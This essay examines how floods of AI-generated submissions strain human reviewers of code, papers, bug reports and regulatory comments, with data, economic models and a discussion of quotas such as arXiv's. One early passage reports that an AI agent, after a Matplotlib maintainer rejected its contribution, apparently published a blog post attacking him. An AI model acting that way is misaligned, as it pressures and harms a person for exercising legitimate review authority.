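# Protecting Human Reviewers from Floods of AI-Generated Submissions

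## Why reviewing has become the scarce step

Many institutions have a person judge work from outsiders before acting on it. Open source software projects do this with proposed code, journals with papers, companies with reports of security flaws, and government agencies with comments on draft regulations. Each of these is a *submission*, and the person who judges it is a *reviewer*, whatever their job title. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks and can submit the results themselves. They now produce submissions in minutes and for very little money, but a reviewer still needs anything from a few minutes to several days to judge each one.

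The general problem is older than AI. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information uses up its recipients' attention, so when information is abundant, attention runs short and an organisation has to decide how to share it out. Simon also thought that people wrongly count only what information costs to produce and send, and leave out the time recipients spend on it.

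Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, applies much the same idea to science. Peer review, on this account, has a few qualified people check a claim before everybody else spends time on it, and so works as a device for managing "qualified human attention". (This is a description of what peer review does now. Refereeing arose late, and partly for the sake of learned societies' public standing.)

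### Four kinds of submission

Contributors to an open source project usually submit a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that almost anybody can post. A *maintainer*, one of the people who look after the project, reads and tests it, may ask for corrections, and then merges or closes it. Most maintainers are volunteers, so reviews are usually unpaid. The contributor gets a fix into software that other people use, and a public record of the work that can help in finding a job. Maintainers have no obligation to review a submission. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's contribution because the project did not accept submissions from agents. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, a blog post accusing Shambaugh of "ego and insecurity" followed, apparently written by the agent.

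A paper sent to a journal goes first to an editor, who performs *triage*, a quick first look that decides which papers get a full review and in what order. If the editor rejects the paper at this stage, it is a *desk rejection*. Otherwise the editor invites outside experts as referees, who mostly work unpaid and are free to decline. Publishers do collect money. RELX's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that at its publisher Elsevier, either individuals and institutions pay to read or authors and their funders pay to publish. Authors seek acceptance for the standing it brings, which universities and grant panels reward. Conferences differ from journals mainly in having a single deadline, so the year's papers reach reviewers all at once. Preprint servers such as arXiv post papers before any peer review, and their moderators check only that a paper is on topic and looks like research. The check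 is short, but somebody has to do it for every paper.

Companies that run a *bug bounty* pay outsiders for finding security flaws in their products. An outsider submits a report describing the flaw and how to trigger it, and a triager tries to reproduce it. Some triagers work for the company and others for a platform, such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne, that handles reports for many customers. A valid report earns its submitter money and reputation. Triagers are formally allowed to refuse to look at a report, but Casey Ellis, who helped to build Bugcrowd's queues, explains in *Needle problem?* (2026) that the platform worked on the principle that nobody should ever dismiss a real flaw. Checking a report that turns out to be nothing takes an hour. A *false rejection*, where the reviewer turns away something that a full review would have found valid, leaves the flaw in place, and the person who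 found it learns that reporting is a waste of effort.

The fourth setting is US rulemaking. A federal agency publishes a proposed rule and opens a *docket*, the public file for that rule, to which citizens, companies and campaign groups can send comments. Agency staff read them at the taxpayer's expense. Instead of acceptance, a commenter hopes for a change in the final rule, or at least an objection on the record that a court might take up later. The law requires the agency to consider what the public sends, so these reviewers cannot decline to look.

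### What used to hold the numbers down

For a long time, most submission channels didn't need to limit volume. A paper took months to write and some hours to referee. Anyone reporting a security flaw first had to find one, which meant understanding the code. Because writing took longer than reviewing, writers' time limited the number of submissions. People also tended to hold back work they thought hopeless, a habit called *self-screening*.

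When submissions cost less to produce, it becomes worthwhile to send ones that are less likely to be accepted. A submission is worth sending if the value of acceptance, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, is greater than the cost of producing it. Suppose a bounty is $500 and a report takes ten hours of work at $30 an hour. The report costs $300, so it is worth writing only if its chance of acceptance is above 60%. If an agent can write the report for $1, the break-even chance drops to one in 500. A submitter can then send 500 reports, have one accepted, and lose nothing, while a triager who gives each report an hour spends 500 hours that the submitter doesn't pay for.

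The example overstates the time needed for obvious junk. A triager can close it in far less than an hour, as Ellis also points out. Most of the time goes to plausible reports that turn out to be wrong. Ruling one out takes a skilled person about an hour, and language models are good at producing plausible text.

Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular open source project used to get roughly two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once. Robinson estimated that each report takes two to eight hours, which nobody had budgeted for. Three reports a week would take 6 to 24 hours, which is already a lot for a volunteer. Two hundred reports would take 400 to 1,600 hours, and the upper figure is most of a working year.

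Large companies have the same problem, even with better staffing. According to Ellis' account of a conference talk by Joe Miller, Microsoft receives around 10,000 vulnerability reports a month, ten times as many as before. At one point 42% of reports contained nothing to fix. That share has since fallen to 24%, but this still means 2,400 such reports a month, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported issue does not exist. Checking them takes at least 2,400 hours a month, the full-time work of roughly 15 engineers. At the old volume of about 1,000 reports a month, even a 42% rate would have taken only 420 hours.

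The other three-quarters of Microsoft's reports did contain something to fix. AI has made real flaws easier to find and fake ones easier to write up, and Ellis guesses that reports of both have grown about tenfold. For example, the security company Aisle used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that much of the internet depends on. Reviewers therefore have to spend time on good submissions as well as on "slop".

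### Load and capacity

*Review load* is the total human time needed to review the submissions that arrive in a given period. *Review capacity* is the total human time available for reviewing in that period. If three reviewers each have ten hours a week and every item takes one hour, their capacity is 30 hours, or 30 items a week. If 20 items arrive in a week, they have ten hours to spare. If 60 arrive every week, the backlog grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks, 300 items are waiting, and a new item at the back of the queue will wait ten weeks. After a year, the backlog is 1,560 items, which would take the team another year to clear even if nothing else arrived.

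Backlogs form even before load passes capacity, because submissions arrive unevenly. In a simple queueing model with one queue and random arrivals and review times, the average number of items waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is load divided by capacity. For a team that can review 30 submissions a week, that average is 2 items at 20 arrivals a week, 9 items at 27 arrivals, and 29 items at 29 arrivals. Going from 27 to 29 arrivals a week more than triples the backlog, so the team can feel as if it has suddenly collapsed when the volume has hardly changed.

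Scientific publishers have the best data on both quantities. RELX (2025) reported that Elsevier received over 3.5 million submissions and published more than 720,000 articles in 2024. For 2025, RELX reported more than 4.2 million submissions and over 795,000 articles. Submissions rose by about 700,000 (20%) and articles by about 75,000 (10%), though the comparison is loose because an article often appears the year after its submission. Elsevier has a little over 37,000 editors, or one for about every 114 manuscripts submitted per year.

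In the first half of 2026, submissions to Elsevier again rose by over 20%, while its published articles rose by 7%, RELX's chief executive, Erik Engstrom, told investors in RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026). Engstrom presented the widening gap as deliberate selectivity. That may well be true, but someone still has to assess the additional submissions.

Submissions to Springer Nature, another large publisher, have grown faster. It received 2.3 million in 2024 (Knowledgespeak, *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements*) and more than 3.1 million in 2025 (Springer Nature, *Annual Report 2025*), an increase of about 35%. ScholarOne, a manuscript system that many journals use, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, after growth of 17% the year before. The ScholarOne figures come from *Is Growth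 Always Good News?* (2026) by Josh Dahl, who runs ScholarOne at its owner, Silverchair.

The publishers' totals don't show how much of this growth is due to AI. Engstrom credited a growing number of researchers, growing research budgets and "productivity tools", and suspected that worries about research integrity were also pushing authors towards established journals. The totals also count some papers more than once, because authors usually submit a rejected paper to another journal. Still, Engstrom recalled that submissions used to grow by high single digits. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites more direct evidence from a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, in which researchers' output of manuscripts rose by 24% to 89% after they took up language models, depending on the field and the researcher. AI seems to account for a large part of the recent jump, but the evidence doesn't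 support a specific percentage.

The evidence on reviewer capacity comes from Silverchair's analysis of eight years of ScholarOne data. *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary by the standards body NISO, reports that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Silverchair's own release (2026) dates the fall to 2018–2025, so the end year is a little uncertain, but the size of the fall is not. Editors needed 2.3 invitations to secure one review in 2018 and need 4.5 now, as those percentages imply.

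Over the same years, the number of invitations slightly more than doubled and the pool of reviewers grew by 54%. In 2018, 100 invitations produced 43 agreed reviews. At the new rate, 200 invitations produce 44. So editors seem to be securing only slightly more reviews than they did in 2018, and the average person in the larger pool seems to agree to about a third fewer. Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning* also reports that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer.

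This decline began years before ChatGPT. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Silverchair itself describes peer review as strained but still working and resists the word "crisis", which seems a fair reading of data that mostly predate the 2026 surge. AI has rapidly increased the load on a system whose capacity was already barely growing.

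### What a gate can change

A *gate* is any rule or procedure that stands between a submission and a reviewer's full attention. It can change how many submissions arrive, how long each takes to review, the order in which reviewers take them, and the reviewers' total capacity. The example of the team of three, with 60 items arriving and time for 30, shows how these effects differ.

Halving arrivals to 30 makes the load equal to capacity but doesn't reduce any existing backlog. Cutting review time to half an hour per item has the same effect, provided the reviews are still good enough to be useful. So does doubling capacity, either by adding three reviewers or by having each current reviewer work twenty hours a week.

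Reviewing capacity is hard to raise because most reviewers are volunteers who can leave. In Achim's model of peer review, reviewers give time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science, so a flood of weak papers can drive them away when editors need them most. Some capacity is still unused, though. Silverchair argues that editors rely most on the least effective ways of finding reviewers, and that invitations based on an existing relationship with the reviewer are accepted most often. NISO notes that reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accept invitations more often than those in the US and western Europe.

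Changing the order, by contrast, does not shrink the pile. Suppose that 6 of the 60 weekly items are worth having. If the reviewers pick at random, they reach about 3 of the 6. If they first spend five minutes on each item, triage takes 5 of their 30 hours and leaves time for 25 full reviews. If triage puts the 6 good items near the front, the team reviews all of them. The backlog then grows by 35 items a week instead of 30, but nobody needed those items, so the team can desk-reject them. If triage ranks a good item too low, desk-rejecting it is a false rejection that probably no one will ever discover.

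Ellis objects to restricting incoming submissions, at least in security. Limits on AI-assisted reports or on newcomers may help temporarily, but a flaw that somebody has found is a risk whether or not the report gets through, and turning the finder away leaves it unfixed. This objection is strong for bug reports, but much less so for a weak paper that its author decides not to submit.

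## How cheap production weakens the signals reviewers rely on

A review queue can be too long for two reasons. Most of the submissions may be *junk*, meaning that they are invalid but look valid until somebody checks them. Or most may be valid but too numerous for anyone to process, which is a problem of *abundance*. People who complain about AI submissions often conflate the two, but measures that reduce junk do very little about abundance.

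The team of three in the earlier example has 30 hours a week and needs an hour per report. If 60 reports arrive in a week and only 6 are valid, a filter that removes all the invalid reports and none of the valid ones cuts the work to 6 hours. If 54 of the 60 are valid, the same filter still leaves 54 hours of work. The backlog then grows by 24 reports a week, all of which deserve an answer. The team would have to review faster, find more people, or decide which valid reports can wait.

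curl, an open source data transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, has had both problems within a year. In *High-Quality Chaos*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), recalls complaining about junk reports all through 2025. The project ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, and when it returned to the HackerOne platform in March, the junk had gone. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and 15–16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. The bounty ended and the AI models improved at around the same time, so it is hard to tell which got rid of the junk.

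By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026). If the share of reports confirmed was about the same as in 2024, curl was confirming roughly one flaw a week, also four to five times the 2024 rate.

Unlike the old junk reports, most of the others describe real bugs. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for an October talk, describes them as technically correct but often wrong about security, because the bugs aren't vulnerabilities. Some are duplicates, because several people run the same tools. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick, so the curl team is shorter of time to assess reports than to fix bugs. Seven reports a week would take 28 hours at four hours each, or 56 hours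 at eight. The team can't ignore them, since some members sell support for curl and, as Stenberg points out, owe those customers secure releases.

Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js support this account, according to etn.se's *New problem*. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, has moved its stable updates to a two-week cycle because AI finds so many bugs (Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026)). This evidence is mostly testimony, and nobody seems to have counted systematically across projects. Still, Stenberg's testimony is more credible because he spent a year complaining about AI reports and had no obvious reason to start praising them.

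### What effort used to reveal

Low-quality submissions are a problem because reviewers can't see quality at once and have to guess it from what is visible at a glance. The number of submissions would be a problem even if they could. The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when such a guess is reasonable. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. If able people find a degree easier to get, there can be a wage premium that makes studying worthwhile for them but not for less able people. Employers can then use the degree to identify able applicants, even if nobody learned anything useful on the course.

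Polished writing can also signal a strong author. Suppose that clear, professional prose gets a paper a serious reading, which any author values at 10 units of effort. Polishing takes a strong author 4 units and a weak author 15, so only the strong author polishes, and an editor can treat polish as a sign of strength. If a language model cuts the effort to 1 unit for either author, both will polish, and the editor learns nothing from it. The signal fails once polishing takes the weak author less effort than the reading is worth. If the effort fell to 1 unit for the strong author but only to 12 for the weak one, polish would work just as well as a signal and waste less effort.

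Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on coding jobs at Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the advertised job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because more tailored proposals tended to take more effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job. After language models came into wide use, tailoring improved a worker's chances much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the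 more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert also modelled the market before AI and simulated removing the signal completely. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers win jobs 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers have little else to go on, because visible characteristics, including reputation on the site, account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. The real market may not have lost the signal completely, so the actual effects could be smaller. Employers in the simulation are hardly worse off, because wages fall by 5%, which roughly makes up for the weaker hires. Editors and bug triagers don't get a similar saving, so losing a signal probably hurts them more.

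### Polish as a bad sign

Polished writing may now mislead reviewers of scientific papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, 2025) collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science and law). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared its word choices with the originals, and used the differences to flag later abstracts as probably AI-assisted. They counted an author as an adopter from the first flagged paper onwards. Compared with similar authors who had not adopted, adopters then increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

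The wider range of 24% to 89% comes from splitting authors into groups. Those who find it hard to write in English gain the most from AI writing tools. The lowest figure, 23.7%, is for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, on arXiv. The highest, 89.3%, is for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, on bioRxiv.

The team measured polish with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence and word length, which they inverted so that a higher score means more complex prose. They measured quality by whether a preprint had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same pattern in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, where they could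 use referees' scores instead of publication.

None of this establishes cause. Someone who starts using AI may be having a productive year anyway. The detector also misses authors who heavily rewrite the model's output, so the flagged papers are probably the ones whose authors put in less effort, which could explain part of the reversal. The reversal is still a problem for editors, because a dense, fluent abstract is a good sign if a person wrote it but a bad one if a model did, and editors can't reliably tell which either. The data also end before reasoning models arrived, so the current size of both effects is unknown.

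Polished writing wasn't an especially fair signal of quality. A good scientist writing in a second language had to work harder to produce it than a mediocre native speaker did, so editors who relied on it must have rejected some sound work. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will now rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would again disadvantage many of the same people. They suggest AI checks as an alternative, though Fourie (2026) argues in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* that authors can learn to pass any check that a journal reduces to rules.

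Preprints can't show how editors react. For that, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, went through 6,957 first submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal whose AI task force they form. Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024–November 2025 than in January 2022–November 2023. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the full rise may be larger. They scored each abstract with Pangram, an AI detector. Submissions with little or no AI writing had fallen, and AI-written text accounted for nearly all the growth. For submissions since ChatGPT's release, the outcomes were:

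| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did authors no visible harm, but their prospects got steadily worse as the AI score rose above 30%. The task force thinks that editors were reacting to weak content and mostly didn't realise that a model had written the text. If so, editors can still recognise weak papers, but they have to read them to do it. Editors desk-rejected about 70% of the 473 mostly AI-written papers, but still sent 144 to referees. Only 15 have been invited to revise, although the published counts imply that a few dozen were still waiting for a decision.

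When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and editors' decisions disappeared. Heavy AI use seems to identify authors whose papers do badly anyway, and the comparison gives no evidence that AI use makes a given author's papers worse. A ban on AI writing might therefore remove a useful warning sign without removing the weak papers.

### When the editor can see only scope

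An editor who understands all this can change the rules. Achim models how much that helps if the editor responds optimally to papers becoming easier to produce. The visible signal in this model is a paper's *scope*, meaning how broad and ambitious it is. Like polish, broad scope used to be hard for weak researchers to achieve.

In the model, each researcher privately knows the quality of their work and chooses its scope. The editor sees the scope but not the quality, and announces beforehand how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. The editor tries to get the most *verified knowledge*, meaning the expected scientific value that review establishes, from the available reviewing hours. Reviewers volunteer more time when an average hour produces more verified knowledge.

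Suppose there are only strong and weak researchers. The editor would like strong researchers to send broad papers and weak ones to send narrow papers, and to spend reviewers' time where it does most good. Everybody in the model likes a deep review, because it is more likely to confirm their claims. A weak researcher will therefore stick to a narrow paper only if

v(broad) − v(narrow) ≤ c(broad) − c(narrow),

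where v is the verified value the weak researcher would get from each kind of paper, with the review that comes with it, and c is the cost of producing it. Say that imitating a strong researcher brings a gain of 6 and costs an extra 8. Weak researchers don't do it. If AI cuts the extra cost to 2, they all will, unless the editor shrinks the gain to 2 or raises the cost back to 6.

An editor can make it harder for weak researchers to imitate strong ones by demanding even broader papers from strong researchers, but reviewers then have to spend time checking the additional material. The editor can instead make imitation less rewarding by reviewing broad papers less deeply, or by reviewing narrow ones more deeply so that weak researchers are content to keep sending them. This need not take more reviewing time, but it gives weaker work more scrutiny than it merits. The editor knows that another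 hour spent on a strong paper would establish more knowledge than the same hour spent on a weak one, but moving the hour would make imitation more attractive, and weak researchers would start sending broad papers.

Making papers easier to produce can help at first, because some research that wasn't worth writing up becomes worthwhile. Once drafting is so easy that everyone takes part, that benefit runs out and only the imitation problem remains. Achim argues that an editor could then take the best arrangement possible with next year's technology and use it this year. It would need the same reviewer hours and verify the same amount, and weak researchers would be even less tempted to cheat because imitation is harder this year. The editor can therefore do at least as well this year as next. Beyond the threshold, easier production never increases the knowledge that a fixed amount of reviewer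 time can verify, and it may reduce it.

When an hour of reviewing achieves less, reviewers give fewer hours, which makes any loss of verified knowledge larger. Achim finds that if the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the time given, this cutback multiplies a small loss by 2/(2 − e), where e is the percentage gain in verified knowledge from 1% more reviewer time. If e is 0.5, the loss is a third larger than if reviewers had kept their hours the same.

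The decline can also level off if the editor gives up on separating researchers and treats all papers alike, because making production even cheaper then changes nothing. To prove that the decline continues, Achim has to assume that the better the researcher, the more reviewer time the editor saves by asking for a broader paper and examining it less deeply.

Hidden quality is the assumption that matters most. If the editor could observe quality, cheaper production would never reduce verified knowledge or the hours that reviewers give. Volume plays no part, because the number of researchers is fixed. The model also holds the cost of reviewing constant while production gets cheaper. Achim shows that better tools for checking, or a more informative first look, would increase both verified knowledge and reviewer time, so real journals could improve if those advance quickly enough. (So could a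 fee that rises with scope, at least in a two-type example.)

The least convincing assumption is that weak researchers want a thorough review. In this model, review can confirm a claim but never embarrasses the person who made it, so researchers always welcome more of it. In reality, researchers with weak papers probably hope for a hurried referee. If so, a thorough review would deter them, and the editor would have less reason to withhold it from strong papers. Achim also proves only that a threshold exists and doesn't estimate where, and we can't tell from the submission figures whether science has passed it. Even past the threshold, society might still benefit overall, because research takes fewer resources to produce.

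### Strain, errors and more submissions

The model in *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) centers on authors who hope for a careless referee. They can try an elite journal with limited space, and a mega-journal takes everything else. Authors have a rough idea of how good their own paper is. As in the bounty example, they submit if the expected reward is at least as large as the burden of trying, which includes the delay. If the extra reward for getting into the elite journal is five times that burden, anyone with at least a 20% chance should submit.

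The less accurate referees are, the more papers they have to handle. Suppose the journal has room for 20 of every 100 papers. If authors knew exactly how good their papers were and referees never made mistakes, only the best 20 would be submitted, and the journal would publish them all. If referees chose at random, every paper would have a 20% chance, so all 100 would be submitted. The journal would still publish 20, but referees would handle five times as many papers without improving the selection. Real journals fall somewhere between these extremes.

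When submissions rise, editors have to ask their best referees to do more or turn to less suitable people, and either way reviews become less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of being accepted, so more authors submit them, and submissions rise again. This feedback loop also makes temporary surges last longer, because the errors they cause keep attracting weak papers. Bergstrom and Gross think the loop is unlikely to continue until everybody submits everything.

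The problem gets worse when there are several elite journals. A rejected author can try the next one, and when reviews are noisy, a rejection is weak evidence that the paper is bad. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of research communities made up of language models, resubmission and growth in the number of researchers together increased submissions by more than the sum of their separate effects. Growth alone hardly changed the number of reviews per active reviewer, since new researchers also review. But AI seems mostly to increase the number of papers each author writes. Kusumegi and colleagues measured such an increase, and those extra papers don't bring additional reviewers.

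The evidence is weakest for the step from workload to errors. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which two panels judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. A repeat in 2021, with five times as many submissions, found the same rate of disagreement. The conference presumably had many more reviewers by then, so the result doesn't rule out that heavier workloads cause errors, but it suggests that more submissions need not make reviews less accurate if the number of reviewers keeps up. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues did find that referees' reports had become harder to read since ChatGPT, mainly because of reports that AI had largely written. Those reports also covered a narrower range of topics. Referees may have used AI because they were overworked, or just because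 it was convenient.

### What would break the loop

With suitable pay for referees, a journal could keep its reviews accurate when submissions surge. Bergstrom and Gross point out that journals don't pay referees, so they can't offer more money when they need more reviewing. In trials, modest payments have sped up reviewing, at least in the short run. But people who review out of duty may start comparing the payment with what their time is worth, and stop reviewing.

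Journals could also make more use of the reviews they already have. Editors could judge revised papers themselves instead of sending them back to referees, and the reviews of a rejected paper could go with it to the next journal. Both save work without turning anyone away, so they would help with a flood of good papers as well as weak ones. The nearest equivalent for curl would be to assess a bug only once, even if five people report it.

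Desk rejection helps too. In the one-journal version of the model, it leaves authors, readers and referees all better off if the editor has reasonable judgment. But journals that share a pool of referees will probably use it too little, because each journal gets the full benefit of an extra review it requests, while tiring the referee also harms the other journals. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* models a cruder filter, a lottery that discards some papers before review. If accuracy is sensitive enough to workload, better decisions about the remaining papers more than make up for the good ones lost. The NeurIPS result is a reason to doubt that accuracy is always that sensitive.

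The last option is to reduce v, the reward for getting in. There is some evidence that rewards contribute to the flood of submissions. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 business schools that had sharply increased their output in a set of 24 journals after a ranking based on those journals appeared in 2005. They matched them with 48 schools that had published similar amounts before the ranking but had responded less to it. After ChatGPT's release, the first group increased its AI-assisted submissions to *Organization Science* more than the second did. The task force admits that the measure of incentives is noisy. A journal can't do much to reduce v by itself, since universities and funders decide what a publication is worth.

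## Quotas and rate limits

A *quota* or *rate limit* caps how many submissions one party may make in a given period. A journal can set such a cap even though it can't change what a publication is worth. Editors can enforce the cap without judging quality or detecting AI, which is probably why so many journals and conferences adopted quotas in 2026.

Quotas differ in what they count. Counting submissions limits the reviewers' work most directly. Counting only rejections is easier on people whose work is good, and counting open items (those still waiting for a decision) limits the backlog. The organiser also has to decide whether the quota applies to the person who uploads the file, every listed author, an account or a whole institution. The period can be a calendar month or year, or a rolling window. *The Accounting Review*, for example, allows each author eight first-round submissions in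 any 24 months (Lawford, 2026, *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*). A quota can also let people transfer unused slots to others. None of the quotas below openly allows this, but some do in practice.

### Two papers a month at arXiv

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. September's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced arXiv's response. Since October 1, 2026, a submitter may send two papers per calendar month and have no more than three active at once.

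Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators restricted only people well above it. It is now unclear what limit would be reasonable. arXiv therefore calls the rule a stopgap that gives it time to work out a reasonable limit and improve its moderation tools.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit large numbers of low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers can wait for days or weeks.

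闻乐 (2026) explains the rules of arXiv's two-slot limit in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A rejected paper still uses up a slot, because a moderator had to look at it. The two slots apply across all of arXiv, so nobody can send two papers to the AI category and two more to machine learning. A submission uses only the submitter's slot, not the other authors'. arXiv makes no exceptions for conference deadlines or backlogs of finished papers, and advises submitters to plan ahead.

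A submitter who withdraws a paper before arXiv announces it gets the quota slot back, even though a moderator may already have spent time on the paper. This gives authors a reason to withdraw a doubtful paper early, which saves moderators the remaining work.

The limit of three active papers dates from 2024. Under the monthly quota alone, an author could send two papers on October 31 and two more on November 1. If the first two are still in moderation, the active limit blocks the fourth. The limit rarely matters for papers that clear moderation in a few days, but it restrains an author whose papers moderators keep putting on hold.

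Total submissions to arXiv haven't fallen so far under its author cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month of the cap. That was 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of almost 3% a month. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether growth has slowed slightly or October was just an ordinary month.

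The total is also a poor measure of how much the moderators benefit. Suppose 1,000 authors each send one sound paper a month, and 20 others each send ten weak ones. A sound paper takes a moderator 10 minutes and a weak one takes 30. A monthly limit of two papers per person cuts the number of papers from 1,200 to 1,040 (13%), but the moderators' work from 267 hours to 187 (30%). If the 1,200 papers had come from 1,200 different people, the limit would have had no effect. Dietterich's statement suggests that arXiv is closer to the first case, though it gives no figures.

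If each submitter sent at most two papers, October's total must have come from at least 21,076 submitters. Lawford points out that a quota limits how many papers each author sends but not the number of authors, so the total can keep rising even if everyone obeys the rule.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) thinks arXiv's submission cap punishes the wrong people. If a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should deal with those authors, but the cap also affects a lab that finishes three papers after two years' work, or a student posting thesis chapters. A mistaken rejection uses up half a month's allowance, which may discourage people from posting early or unusual work. Avasthi also objects to making the pace of public science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. Scientists who use AI well reach the limit first, and they may be the people who should be working in the open.

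A limit of two papers a month does little harm to a lab that finishes three in one month, because it can post the third the next month. It does much more harm to somebody who finishes three good papers every month, whose backlog would grow by 12 papers a year. arXiv can't tell such a person from a spammer without reading the papers, which is the work it is trying to limit.

Co-authors can also get round the cap by taking turns to submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted on the day after the announcement that large collaborations would do this. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and Avasthi notes that the same advice would work for a *paper mill*, a business that produces fake or worthless papers for sale. A group of five can pool its members' slots and send ten papers a month. That seems fair for an honest collaboration, since each member could have sent two papers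 anyway, but it means that the cap restrains a lone spammer much more than an organised one.

### Choosing which papers to send

A quota also affects which papers authors submit. An author with ten finished papers and no limit may well send all ten. With a quota of two, the author has to choose which to send. Lawford calls this choice *curation* and proves a lemma about it.

Suppose an author has M papers, can submit only K of them, and expects a higher return from a more valuable paper. The author will then submit the K most valuable, because swapping any of them for a less valuable paper would lower the expected return. Writing another paper never makes this selection worse, since the new paper replaces the least valuable of the K if it is better and otherwise leaves the selection unchanged.

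Lawford also calculates how good the selection will be. If the values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected mean value of the submitted papers is

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)).

With ten papers, the expected values from worst to best are 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 10/11. The best two average 9.5/11, or 0.86, while all ten average 0.5. If AI lets the same author write 50 papers, the best two average 0.97. So making papers easier to produce can improve what reviewers see, as long as there is a quota. In Achim's model, which has no quota, making papers easier to produce eventually stops helping and may do harm.

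The quota raises the average value of the papers reviewed but lowers their total value, from 5 for all ten papers to 1.7 for the best two. Reviewers should therefore read all ten if they have time. If they have time for only two, the average value per review is 0.86 with the quota, compared with 0.5 if they pick at random.

All of this depends on authors being able to rank their own work. Lawford cites a survey by Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in which authors at a major computer science conference gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance. The actual acceptance rate was about 25%. Such overconfidence badly undermines self-screening based on cost. If a paper is worth submitting only when its chance of acceptance is above 50%, an author who puts that chance at 70% will submit it even when the real chance is 25%. Overconfidence does less harm under a quota, because an author who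 overrates every paper by the same factor still ranks them correctly.

Su and colleagues (2026), whom Lawford also cites, found that authors' rankings of their own papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) predicted later citations better than the referees' scores did. The result is encouraging even though citations are an imperfect measure, partly because authors can promote the paper they like best.

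An imperfect ranking still improves quality. If an author picks the best two of ten half the time and picks at random the other half, the average quality is 0.68. If the author always picks at random, the average stays at 0.5, and the quota reduces volume without improving quality.

A more serious problem is that authors rank papers by what they expect to gain. If an ambitious AI-polished paper is more likely to get past a tired editor than a careful, modest one, the author may use the slot for the ambitious one. Lawford's model also includes only one journal, but an author may send their two best papers to a more prestigious journal and the best of the rest to the one with the quota. The remaining papers can go to journals without quotas, where they may reach the same referees.

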